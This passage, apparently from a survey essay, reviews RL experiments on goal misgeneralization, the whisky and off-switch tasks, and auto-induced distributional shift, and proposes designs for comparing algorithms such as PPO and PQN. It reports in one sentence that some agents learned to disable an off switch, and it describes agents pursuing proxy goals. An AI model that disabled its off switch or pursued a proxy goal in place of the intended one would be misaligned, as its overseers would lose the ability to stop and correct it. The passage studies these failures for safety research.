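Leike and colleagues explained the whisky result by saying that the Sarsa agent stays sober because it is *on-policy*. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes the standard distinction in its section *On-Policy Learning*. An *off-policy* learner, such as Q-learning, learns the value of the best policy whatever the agent does. An on-policy learner, such as Sarsa, learns the value of the policy the agent is carrying out, including any reward lost by exploring.

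Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, argue that the distinction does not predict how agents behave in such tasks. They separate the action that an agent's policy chooses from the action that the environment executes. A supervisor who takes over the controls can make the two differ, as can a damaged motor or a drink. To the usual description of a task they add a function

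P(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that the environment executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary task this is simply the probability that the policy gives to a.

Q-learning's target does not include this function. The reward and the next state come from the executed action, and the target then adds the highest estimate in the next state, as though whichever action the agent chose there would be executed. Langlois and Everitt prove that if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, Q-learning converges on the best policy for a world in which nothing interferes with the agent's choices, even though the agent never trains in such a world.

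Sarsa's target depends on the next action, which can be defined in two ways here. *Virtual Sarsa* uses the action that the policy chooses, while *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that the environment executes. The researchers also tested an evolution strategy, which tries many policies and moves towards those with the highest total reward, without estimating the value of individual actions.

They ran all four on a smaller version of the whisky task, two squares high and four wide. After the agent drank the whisky, a random action replaced its choice 90% of the time, and the random actions mostly led away from the gold. An agent that chose to go right, towards the gold, went right only 19% of the time and went left or down 72% of the time.

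| Algorithm | What follows the reward in its target | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Highest estimate in the next state | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Estimate for the chosen action | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Estimate for the executed action | No |
| Evolution strategy | No estimate, only the total reward of the episode | No |

The published learning curves are averages over 15 runs per algorithm, but an appendix gives the number as 10. The discrepancy hardly matters because, according to the same appendix, every run of a given algorithm ended in the same behaviour. In a separate task with an off switch, the algorithms that drank left the switch alone, while those that did not drink learned to disable it.

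Virtual Sarsa drinks like Q-learning even though it is on-policy, learning from the choices of its current policy without taking a maximum. This result counts against the usual explanation, which attributes drinking to off-policy learning. Whether an algorithm drinks depends on which next action enters its target.

By the textbook's definition, an on-policy learner evaluates the policy that the agent is carrying out. Virtual Sarsa does not meet this definition when the agent is drunk, because the agent is then not carrying out the policy that Virtual Sarsa evaluates. A defender of the old explanation could therefore say that the on-policy label fits the whisky results, but it fits only because it now restates which action enters the target. The label also fails to predict differences between algorithms that are on-policy by anyone's definition.

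A second experiment by Langlois and Everitt shows such differences. The agent chose among three slot-machine arms with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but the environment favoured the arms that the policy gave low probability. The experiment included REINFORCE, a classic policy-gradient algorithm. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

| Algorithm | Chance of choosing the arms worth 1, 0 and −1 | Reward per episode |
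|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Evolution strategy | 0.02, 0.33, 0.65 | 0.55 |
| REINFORCE | 0.51, 0.49, 0.00 | −0.54 |

The environment reversed the algorithms' choices, and only the evolution strategy learned to choose the worst arm to get the best one. The three value-based algorithms correctly learned each arm's reward but chose the best arm without allowing for the reversal. Empirical Sarsa behaved like the other two value-based algorithms because it allows for interference with later actions but not with the current one, and these episodes lasted a single step.

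REINFORCE did worst. Langlois and Everitt leave its behaviour for future work, but its update rule suggests a reason. Each time the environment executes the arm worth −1, REINFORCE lowers the probability of choosing that arm, which makes the environment execute it more often.

All of these are differences in targets, and the proofs show this especially clearly. They concern what Q-learning and Sarsa converge to after unlimited experience of every action in every state, so neither poor exploration nor early stopping can explain the result. Exploration noise is one of the modifications that the theory covers, so the cliff walk is a special case. There, the agent chooses the move with the highest estimate, but one time in ten another move may replace it.

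The framework also shows that learned behaviour can depend on which action the program records. In the whisky task, the update uses the action that the environment executed. If one line of the program were changed to record the action that the agent chose instead, the staggering would be treated as part of the environment's dynamics, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa would learn to avoid the whisky, even though the algorithm, the reward and the agent's experience of the grid would be the same.

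### A game against one's past self

In the whisky task, the algorithms differ in whether they allow for interference. Algorithms can also differ in how far ahead they look, sometimes without the designer's knowledge. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners whose behaviour changes the situations they later face. One of its tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move.

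| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward for the current move by 0.5 but lowers the reward for the next move by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per move, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The agent cannot observe its previous move. The researchers made the agent *myopic* by setting the discount γ to 0, so its return is just the reward for the current move. A myopic agent should defect, and agents trained with REINFORCE almost always learned to.

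Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning learning algorithms. It trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. The reward table and discount stayed the same, and each agent still learned by myopic REINFORCE. But many agents now cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements.

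The method ranks agents by their reward on the last move of each interval. An agent that has just switched to defection earns 0.5 and ranks highly. On its next defection it earns −0.5, while steady cooperators still earn 0. Over time the ranking favours cooperators, even though each update pushes towards defection. The method therefore introduces a different target, though an engineer might regard it as only tuning.

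To check this, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximised the reward summed over several moves. Cooperation appeared again, but only when the sum covered more than one move. Population-based training produced cooperation even when it replaced agents after every move. A longer horizon is therefore enough to produce cooperation, but it does not explain all of it.

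The remaining cause is clearest in myopic Q-learning, which optimises only the current reward. Krueger and colleagues ran it with an exploration rate of 0.1 and without population-based training. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating on about 80 to 90% of its moves.

The explanation is a correlation between the agent's current move and its previous one. Whatever the agent did last time, defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating. But an agent that currently prefers cooperation makes that move 95% of the time, so most of its cooperative moves follow other cooperative moves. They earn on average

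0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−1) = −0.05

An agent that currently prefers defection mostly defects after defecting, and its defections earn on average

0.95 × (−0.5) + 0.05 × 0.5 = −0.45

Q-learning here averages the rewards for each action over the agent's whole history. Most instances of each action come from runs of that action, so the average reward for cooperating can equal or exceed the average for defecting, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

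The mistake can sustain itself. When a cooperating agent defects by chance, it usually earns 0.5, and after enough of these defections its estimate for defection becomes the higher one. The agent then switches to defecting, earns −0.5 on every defection after the first, and soon switches back. In the cooperating runs, both estimates stayed around −0.07. An agent that usually defects also keeps doing so, because cooperating by chance nearly always earns it −1. Its estimates settled at about −0.45 for defection and −0.92 for cooperation.

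These agents diverged because of different experience. They had the same algorithm, target and starting conditions, but early random moves led them into different habits, and the results of those habits then gave them evidence for continuing. In a larger set of 30 runs, which includes the original five, 10 agents learned to cooperate most of the time and the others learned to defect. An experimenter who ran the algorithm once could have concluded either that it learns to cooperate or that it learns to defect.

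The finding is also fragile, because Krueger and colleagues obtained it only by giving each agent an invented memory of defecting after a defection and by setting the move before the first one to cooperation. Every agent learned to defect without that start. The cooperation it produced lasted through runs of 50,000 moves, compared with 3,000 in the main experiment. The REINFORCE agents started differently, so comparing them with the Q-learning agents does not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

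In a further experiment that supports the explanation, the researchers rotated agents among several copies of the game, so that each agent faced the consequences of another agent's previous move. This broke the correlation, and no Q-learning agent then cooperated most of the time. Rotation also reduced cooperation among agents trained with population-based training to nearly the level of agents trained without it, although small populations with very frequent replacements still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

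The same comparison gave mixed results in a simulated news service. A network predicted which of ten kinds of article a user would click. Showing an article made that type of user more interested in similar ones, and satisfied users came back more often. In 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions more accurate than ordinary training did, but it also changed the users' interests more and altered the mix of users faster. Both methods used accuracy as the measure of success. At accuracies below 60%, however, population-based training changed the users less than ordinary training did. Rotating the learners among copies of the service did not help.

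### When the targets agree

Krueger and colleagues conclude that a measure of performance specifies an agent's ends and the choice of algorithm helps determine the means. Their experiments and the whisky task support this. But agents can use different means towards the same rewarded outcome without having acquired different goals.

The agent described earlier learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem. Langlois and Everitt note that the objectives behind their algorithms are equivalent when the environment always executes the chosen action. In such a maze, Q-learning, both kinds of Sarsa and the evolution strategy therefore have the same best policy, which is to go to the line. None of their targets refers to colour or shape, so the theory that explains the whisky results well gives no reason to expect one algorithm to choose the gem more often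 than another.

The agents in these studies could rarely have revealed such a preference anyway. Langlois and Everitt's agents stored separate values for each square, so they had no learned value for an object they had never met. Krueger's game has no new situations. Neural networks can apply what they have learned to new situations, and Leike and colleagues tested two algorithms that use them, Rainbow and A2C. The agents learned to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and the researchers then moved the edge of the lake by one square. Average returns fell to −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. The agents no longer navigated competently, so their behaviour gave no evidence about which goal either algorithm had taught them.

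## Choosing tasks that leave the goal ambiguous

Comparing learned goals requires a task that can reveal them, which the lava task could not do. At least two goals must earn the same reward in training but require different behaviour in some test, and every algorithm must learn the task well enough to remain competent in that test. Langosco and colleagues add that training needs enough variety, because otherwise agents tend to memorise sequences of moves that fail in any new level.

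### Goals that earn the same reward

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define exactly when a training level gives an agent no reason to prefer the intended goal to a proxy. Let V(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the intended goal, and V′(π, θ) its expected return if the proxy earned the reward instead. The level is *non-distinguishing* if

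argmax V′(π, θ) ⊆ argmax V(π, θ)

where argmax stands for the set of policies with the highest value. In words, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, so an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing. The condition runs in one direction because training pays for the intended goal, and an agent that pursues that goal perfectly cannot lose reward by doing so.

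In one task, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. If the cheese is in the top left corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse whose goal is only to reach the corner can go there and wait until time runs out, so the level separates the goals. If the cheese is in the corner but walls block the mouse from reaching it, the level also counts as non-distinguishing because every policy earns 0, but the mouse learns nothing from it. The researchers' generator placed walls at random without checking for a path, so even the best agents could not solve every test level. A shortest-path search before training would remove unsolvable levels.

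Most tasks have more than two candidate goals. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists several for CoinRun, where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level: collecting the coin and going to the end, going to the end regardless of the coin, and always travelling right. Moving the coin distinguishes the first goal from the other two, but does not distinguish those two from each other. Two algorithms could therefore produce agents with different goals that behave identically in the test.

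The post conjectures that agents tend to learn the simplest goal that works in training, because a simple goal constrains fewer of the network's weights, so more weight settings produce it. That would support the case that different algorithms converge on the same goal. A reader replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more, which would give the algorithm more influence over the goal. Neither the post nor the reply included an experiment.

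### How many levels should separate the goals

Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing different goals earns different rewards. Suppose that groups of agents trained with different algorithms have the same network, inputs and rewards, and that each group has enough seeds. When α is 0, any lasting difference between the groups must then come from the algorithm. As α rises, the reward plays a larger part in determining which goal the agents learn.

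When α is small, training may do little to determine which goal the agent learns. If returns range from 0 to 1, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the levels that don't distinguish the goals and at most 1 on each level that does, so its average return is at most α below the best. For example, if 1% of levels distinguish the goals and training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best return, it can stop with an agent that ignores the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that whenever α is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, some acceptable policy pursues the proxy.

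The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not how likely an agent is to learn it. These tasks are useful because that likelihood can depend on the algorithm. But algorithms can also differ in how far they fall short of the best return. One that stops 0.05 short leaves more room for a proxy than one that stops 0.01 short, even if both assign credit in the same way, so the arms should reach similar returns before anyone compares their goals.

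Full ambiguity lets the choice of algorithm have the most influence on which goal an agent learns, but it can also hide a difference between algorithms. If every agent in both arms chooses colour when α is 0, the results will show no difference, even if one algorithm needs 10 separating levels to switch to shape and the other needs 1,000. Varying α would reveal that difference.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues set α to 0, to values from 0.001% to 10%, and to 100%. With the cheese usually in the corner, agents trained on randomly drawn levels went to the corner until α reached about 10%. The researchers also tried methods in which an adversary keeps returning the agent to levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best attainable return and the agent's own. All of these methods taught the agent to pursue the cheese when α was 1%, and some did so at lower values. At 0, there were no separating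 levels for the adversary to find. An experimenter who tried only 0 and 10% would probably have missed the difference between the methods. All of them used the same algorithm to update the policy, so the difference came from the levels on which the agents trained and is not evidence about credit assignment.

The share of separating levels that ordinary training needs also varies between tasks. It was about 10% in a task with keys and chests, but only about 1% in a task where the proxy was reaching a dish that usually held the cheese. In CoinRun, 2% was enough, and that was the smallest nonzero share Langosco and colleagues tried. A new comparison should therefore space its shares widely, for example at 0, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. It should also record how many separating levels each arm has trained on, since much longer training made agents slightly more likely to pursue the cheese in the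 dish task.

In the maze with the yellow line, a separating level could contain a red line worth 10 and a yellow gem worth nothing. A second series of runs should reward the gem instead. An algorithm that learns quickly from rare levels will need few separating levels in either series, while one that favours colour will need more of them to teach its agents shape than to teach them colour.

### The tasks of Langosco and colleagues

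Langosco and colleagues adapted their main tasks from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels. All their game-playing agents learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The agents received the games' pixels as input.

| Task | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent usually did |
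|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end, often past the coin |
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the upper right corner of a maze | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Line versus gem | Yellow line in a random place | Red line and yellow gem | Went to the gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

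An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level will touch some coins by accident, so the researchers measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, so the coin still had some influence on them. When the researchers let agents pass through the wall at the end of the level, the agents kept running. This suggests that they had learned to go right rather than to reach the wall, although the critic gave the highest value to positions beside the wall.

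In the corner task, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was often elsewhere in it. In CoinRun, by contrast, separating the coin from the end of the level in 2% of levels was enough to reduce the equivalent error. One likely reason is that an agent heading for the corner passes close to any cheese nearby, so it loses little by going to the corner first. A coin in the middle of a CoinRun level is much further from the end. The distance between the two goals may therefore matter as much as the number of levels that separate them.

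In the keys and chests task, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Chests were plentiful in training, so an agent that concentrated on collecting keys did well. When keys were plentiful instead, the agent made detours to collect keys it could not use. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, displayed in the top right corner of the screen.

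A key brings no reward until the agent opens a chest, so this task may be the best of the four for detecting differences in how algorithms assign credit to earlier actions. It is also the hardest to interpret. An agent that only collected keys would earn nothing in training, so the agent must have learned some mixture of collecting keys and opening chests. Collecting surplus keys also wastes little except time, so it is hard to tell whether the agent has keys as a goal or collects them out of harmless habit.

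The line-versus-gem task offers the simplest choice. The yellow line appeared in random places, so the agent could not use location as a proxy for the goal. At test time, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

### The same choice in a smaller maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated this experiment with the original code and found a flaw in the display. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels but shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In the largest mazes, which are 25 squares wide, this leaves each square two or three pixels across. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow.

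A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent has no preference between the objects. It goes to whichever one it can see and otherwise ends up at either with equal probability. If the objects vanish independently, both are visible in 40% of levels, only the gem in 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. The agent then reaches the gem first with probability

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.65

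An agent with no preference would therefore appear to prefer the gem 65% of the time. The published figure of 89% is still well above that, but it is weaker evidence of a preference than it first appears.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version. They drew new lines and gems in eight pure colours and fixed the maze at 5 by 5 squares. They also removed dead ends, so that neither object could block the way to the other, and ended each test episode when the agent reached either object. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor (GPU) instead of 40 hours. Training 100 seeds for each of two algorithms would therefore take about 133 GPU hours, compared with 8,000 for the original maze.

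The researchers kept PPO and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, each with its own seed and 10 million training steps. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels and measured competence by average episode length. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach a goal object, and a random agent took 96. This average can mislead, since an agent that solves most levels quickly but gets stuck in the rest could have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4, but the researchers found that this rarely happened.

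To measure preference, the researchers counted how often the agent reached each object first. The maze was so small that an agent sometimes stepped on one object while heading for the other. When they paired the yellow line with an invisible object, the agent stepped on the invisible one about 20% of the time. An agent that always headed for the gem would therefore seem to choose the line about one time in five, so they treated 80% as a complete preference.

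Most of the 100 agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. Several stayed competent but had no preference. The agents' preferences differed when the line was green, as described earlier, and some agents lost their competence when it was blue.

These agents differed only in their seed, but the seed determined both the initial weights and the training levels, and the study does not separate their effects. A comparison of algorithms could separate them by giving each seed the same levels with every algorithm, as long as the algorithms train on the levels in the same order.

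In a larger experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but strongly preferred purple lines. Two agents treated white and yellow lines alike, as though they ignored blue.

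The researchers used several statistical tools to search the results for unusual agents, and such a search will always find some. But each agent completed 1,000 levels per pair, so chance in the testing does not explain a strong preference. If one agent in 512 has a given goal, each arm of a comparison with 20 seeds per algorithm has only about a 4% chance of including such an agent. An unusual goal that appears in only one arm is therefore weak evidence that the algorithms differ.

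### What the pixels can distort

The changes between red, green and blue lines led Ramanauskas and Şimşek to their explanation. A computer image consists of three grids of numbers, or *channels*, one each for red, green and blue. The pure colours they used had only the lowest or highest value in each channel.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
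| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |

An agent earns the same reward whether it learns to find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. An agent that uses only the green channel can barely detect a red line, so when it must choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem and appears to prefer colour. If the line is green, the same agent sees it as equally bright as the gem, so it may choose the line for its familiar shape and appear to prefer shape. An agent that uses only the red channel will do the opposite.

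This could produce a false result in a comparison of algorithms. Suppose algorithm A mostly produces agents that use the green channel and algorithm B mostly produces agents that use the red one. In a test with a green line, A would appear to favour shape and B colour, while a test with a red line would show the reverse. The agents would actually have learned different features, an interesting difference that has little to do with colour and shape as people understand them. An experimenter can detect this by running both tests and offering each agent a red line and a green line together.

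The evidence for the channel explanation is good but incomplete. In the first experiment, far fewer agents chose the red line than the green one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the background textures, whose colours were spread unevenly across the channels. On plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. Agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts, but this relationship accounted for only 56% of the variation between agents. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned both colour and shape.

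The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line was visible only in the red channel, so the researchers expected no goal misgeneralization. But when they offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for the line and half for the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

Grey backgrounds make a line visible in all three colour channels. They removed the difference in results between red and green lines, but more agents lost their competence in the tests. Keeping the black background and varying the colour of the training line between runs might therefore work better.

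Drawing the maze differently can reverse the result. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also used PPO and pixel mazes. They trained agents to reach an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes, then tested them on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, for 100 episodes each. Shape guided the agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of the original result with the line and the gem. Red, green and blue each used a single channel, so they shared no channels with each other, whereas yellow shares one with red and one with green.

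The balance also depended on the particular object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Agents trained on objects as black as the maze walls learned to rely on shape. In a model that Brown and Young fitted to their results, the cross had a strength of 8.9, red 4.5, the diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. They trained only one agent for each sequence of tasks, so chance may have affected individual cases, but the cross was also the strongest feature on average.

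An object for comparing algorithms should have a color and a shape that influence agents' choices about equally. If a red cross makes agents choose shape under every algorithm, it will reveal no difference between them. A red diamond is closer to balanced, so a small effect of the algorithm could change which feature agents choose. A short pilot can find such an object, but the main comparison should then use new seeds, because the object may have looked balanced in the pilot by chance.

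Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided colour channels by giving the agent a separate grid for each kind of object, with a 1 where the object was and 0 elsewhere. This removed incidental effects of colour, but it also ruled out colour and shape as possible goals. It also made the cheese and the dish equally easy to detect, so they added copies of the dish's grid, six in total, to encourage agents to rely on the dish.

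Copies have an advantage over brightness as a way to adjust a task. In the earlier example of the glow and the hum, two update rules divided the value differently because the hum was stronger. If the same kind of learner instead receives six copies of the dish and one of the cheese, all of strength 1, both rules give the dish six sevenths of the value. Neural networks are more complicated, but the example suggests that a difference in brightness alone can make algorithms disagree. An experimenter who finds a gap between two algorithms should check whether it remains when both objects are equally bright.

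### Faults that look like goals

A task can also fail because the agents learn something its designers did not consider. Shah and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralization in several kinds of learning system, and some of their examples took a lot of adjustment. In one, Monster Gridworld, an agent earns reward by collecting apples while five monsters chase it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. Training episodes were short, so monsters were a danger throughout. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* describes a longer test episode in which the agent kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone.

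In early versions, the agent learned to run away from the monsters instead of collecting shields. The team solved this by making the monsters faster than the agent. Counting the shields collected in each episode would have revealed the problem, but the return alone might not have, because an agent that dodges well can still collect apples. An experimenter comparing algorithms should count shields for every algorithm, since they may differ in whether they learn to dodge monsters or collect shields.

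Other agents seemed to wander almost at random. As I recall, the team's leading guess was that the apples and shields were so close together that planning a route helped the agents little. An experimenter can check for this by comparing an agent's route to an object with the shortest one, and by spreading the objects out to see whether the agent still finds them.

The team found no algorithm that worked on a version in which training never ended, and the agent typically did not even learn to collect shields. They eventually removed the shields and changed the task to chopping trees, which the agent did learn. The 5 by 5 maze is less likely to cause this problem, because random moves reach a goal object after about 96 steps, so any algorithm that explores at all will soon find the reward. PPO's success there does not guarantee that a value-based agent will succeed, so a pilot should confirm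 that each algorithm reaches nearly the best return.

The team also dropped many ideas that gave no clean result. In one, a language model that summarised news sometimes invented facts when summarising essays that contained few, but too erratically to count as competently pursuing a goal. Published tasks are therefore mostly ones in which the researchers' algorithm learned a clear proxy, and this selection alone may make another algorithm look less consistent on them. Experimenters can reduce this bias by adjusting the task with all the algorithms, looking only at training performance, and fixing the design before they run any conflict test.

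An agent can look fairly competent in a conflict test without choosing between the two objects. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made both objects in their maze invisible, some agents still reached one in an average of 38 steps, compared with 96 for a random agent. They had apparently learned to search the maze without relying on seeing the goal. Experimenters should therefore also test every agent with one visible object at a time and with none.

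## Comparing value-based, actor-critic and policy-gradient agents

Most algorithms that an experimenter could train on a task with an ambiguous goal belong to one of three families, and the same reward changes different outputs in each. Value-based algorithms such as Q-learning estimate the return of each action. Policy-gradient algorithms such as REINFORCE learn only action probabilities. Actor-critic algorithms such as PPO learn both action probabilities and a critic, which estimates the return from the current situation.

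### One rewarded episode

Q-learning, as in the cliff walk, moves its estimate for an action towards the reward plus the discounted highest estimate in the next state. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, has no estimates to update. It changes the network's weights, θ, by

θ ← θ + β G ∇ log π(a | s)

where β is the policy's learning rate, G is the return from that step onwards, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. An actor-critic replaces G with the critic's prediction error and uses the same error to correct the critic:

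δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

θ ← θ + βδ ∇ log π(a | s)

Suppose an agent crosses squares A, B and C of a maze and then reaches the yellow line, which earns a reward of 10. Each square offers two moves, forward and sideways, and the agent happens to go forward every time. With γ at 0.9, the return is 8.1 from A, 9 from B and 10 from C. All estimates start at 0, and both moves start equally likely. The learning rate is 0.5 for estimates and 0.1 for the policy.

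| Algorithm | Estimates at A, B and C after the episode | Chance of going forward at A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0, 0, 5 (for going forward) | Follows from the estimates |
| REINFORCE | None | 0.69, 0.71, 0.73 |
| Actor-critic | 0, 0, 5 (for the square) | 0.50, 0.50, 0.73 |

The policy keeps a score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. At C, REINFORCE raises the score for going forward by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5, or 0.5, and lowers the other score by the same amount. This raises the probability of going forward from 0.50 to 0.73. REINFORCE also makes the moves at A and B more likely, and it would have done the same for a pointless detour. Q-learning and the actor-critic change only their outputs at C, as the temporal-difference learner did on the three-step path.

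The families also differ in what their networks have to represent. A finished Q-network must output 8.1 for going forward at A and 10 at C, so it has to represent the distance to the line. A finished policy chooses the same action at both squares. Anything that reveals the distance to the goal, such as a wall that comes into view near the end of a level, is therefore more useful to a network that predicts value than to one that only picks a direction. This is a reason to expect the families to learn different proxies, but it doesn't prove that they do.

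### What changes between DQN and PPO

Comparing DQN with PPO, the best-known value-based and actor-critic algorithms, would not isolate the effect of credit assignment, because the two differ in many other ways. DQN, or deep Q-network, is Q-learning with a neural network. Most of the goal misgeneralization results described so far used PPO.

| | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Network outputs | A value for each action | A probability for each action and one value for the situation |
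| Experience | Random samples from a large store of old moves | The latest moves, usually from many copies of the game |
| Exploration | Random moves at a set rate | Sampling from the policy's own probabilities |
| Targets | Reward plus the highest estimate from an older, frozen copy of the network | A blend of actual rewards and the critic's estimates |
| Limit on policy change | None | Each update can move the policy only so far |

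If 70% of PPO agents preferred the yellow gem and only 40% of DQN agents did, any of the differences listed in the table could explain the gap. DQN's replay buffer, which stores old moves, might be enough on its own, since the agent keeps training on moves it made when it was still acting almost at random.

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, removed two of these differences. Their algorithm, the parallelised Q-network or PQN, has neither a store of old moves nor a frozen copy. It learns from the latest moves in many copies of the game, as PPO does, and relies mainly on layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, to keep training stable. Working backwards from the end of a batch of moves, PQN calculates the targets

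Rₜ = rₜ + γ [λRₜ₊₁ + (1 − λ) max Q(sₜ₊₁, a′)]

where λ sets how much each target relies on what actually happened later. At λ = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. At 0.65, the best of the values that Gallici and colleagues tried on ten Atari games, the episode above gives targets of 3.4, 5.9 and 10, so a single episode moves the estimates at A, B and C to 1.7, 2.9 and 5. The higher λ is, the more the agent's own exploratory moves enter its targets, which is how Rainbow's three-step returns kept it away from the whisky.

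PQN is the better algorithm to compare with PPO, but the two still explore differently, and a PPO arm would need layer normalisation too. They may also respond differently to the same data. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) describes both as learning from on-policy data and offers the hypothesis that they differ mainly because PQN is value-based and PPO is policy-based. Collecting experience from more copies of the game improved PPO's performance but did not significantly improve PQN's. Gallici and colleagues, however, maintain that PQN is off-policy, because it explores with one policy and its targets assume another. On a task like the cliff walk, that difference would be enough to make the two algorithms behave differently, whatever they had learned about the goal.

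### Changing one thing at a time

A cleaner design starts from REINFORCE and reaches a value-based agent in steps.

| Arm | What multiplies ∇ log π(a given s) | What chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | G | The policy |
| Learned baseline | G − V(s) | The policy |
| Bootstrapped returns | r + γV(s′) − V(s) | The policy |
| Action values | Nothing, as there is no separate policy | The estimates Q(s, a) |

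Adding a baseline leaves the average update as it was. The term that V(s) contributes, averaged over the actions, is

V(s) × Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = V(s) × ∇ Σ π(a | s) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. Suppose two equally likely moves have returns of 10 and 8. REINFORCE strengthens whichever move the agent makes, though it strengthens the better one more. With a baseline of 9, the agent strengthens the better move by 1 and weakens the other by 1. Both versions shift the policy towards the better move at the same average rate, and the baseline only removes noise. If these two arms nevertheless learned different goals, noise would be the likely cause, provided that the critic has its own network. In a shared network, the critic's errors also shape the features that the actor uses, so sharing deserves an arm of its own.

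*Bootstrapping* means replacing later rewards with the agent's own estimate of them. Unlike the baseline, it changes the average update for as long as the estimates are wrong. An experimenter can introduce it gradually by lowering λ from 1 to 0 in the critic's targets and the actor's updates. A preference for the gem that rises or falls steadily with λ would be much better evidence of bootstrapping's effect than a single difference between two arms.

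The experimenter should split the move to action values further, because it changes the critic's output, the way the agent explores and the learning target. The critic can first estimate a value for every action while the actor still chooses. The experimenter can then remove the actor and draw actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/T), choosing the temperature T to keep exploration close to the actor's. This arm should use Sarsa's target, and only the last arm should use the maximum over next-action values.

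*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) reports a comparison that resembles part of this sequence. It tests PPO-V, PPO-Q and PQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. PPO-V and PPO-Q are apparently named for critics that estimate the value of situations and actions, respectively. Two details of the set-up suit a comparison of scores better than a comparison of goals. First, each algorithm used the network from its public implementation, so the networks could differ as well as the algorithms. Second, the PPO agents sampled their actions in training but always took the most probable action in evaluation. An agent that would set off towards the gem 60% of the time when sampling would therefore do so every time in evaluation, making a mild preference look like a complete one.

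Plain REINFORCE may be too noisy to master the task. If so, its agents could not be used to study learned goals, and the sequence would have to start from REINFORCE with a learned baseline.

### The actor and the critic in CoinRun

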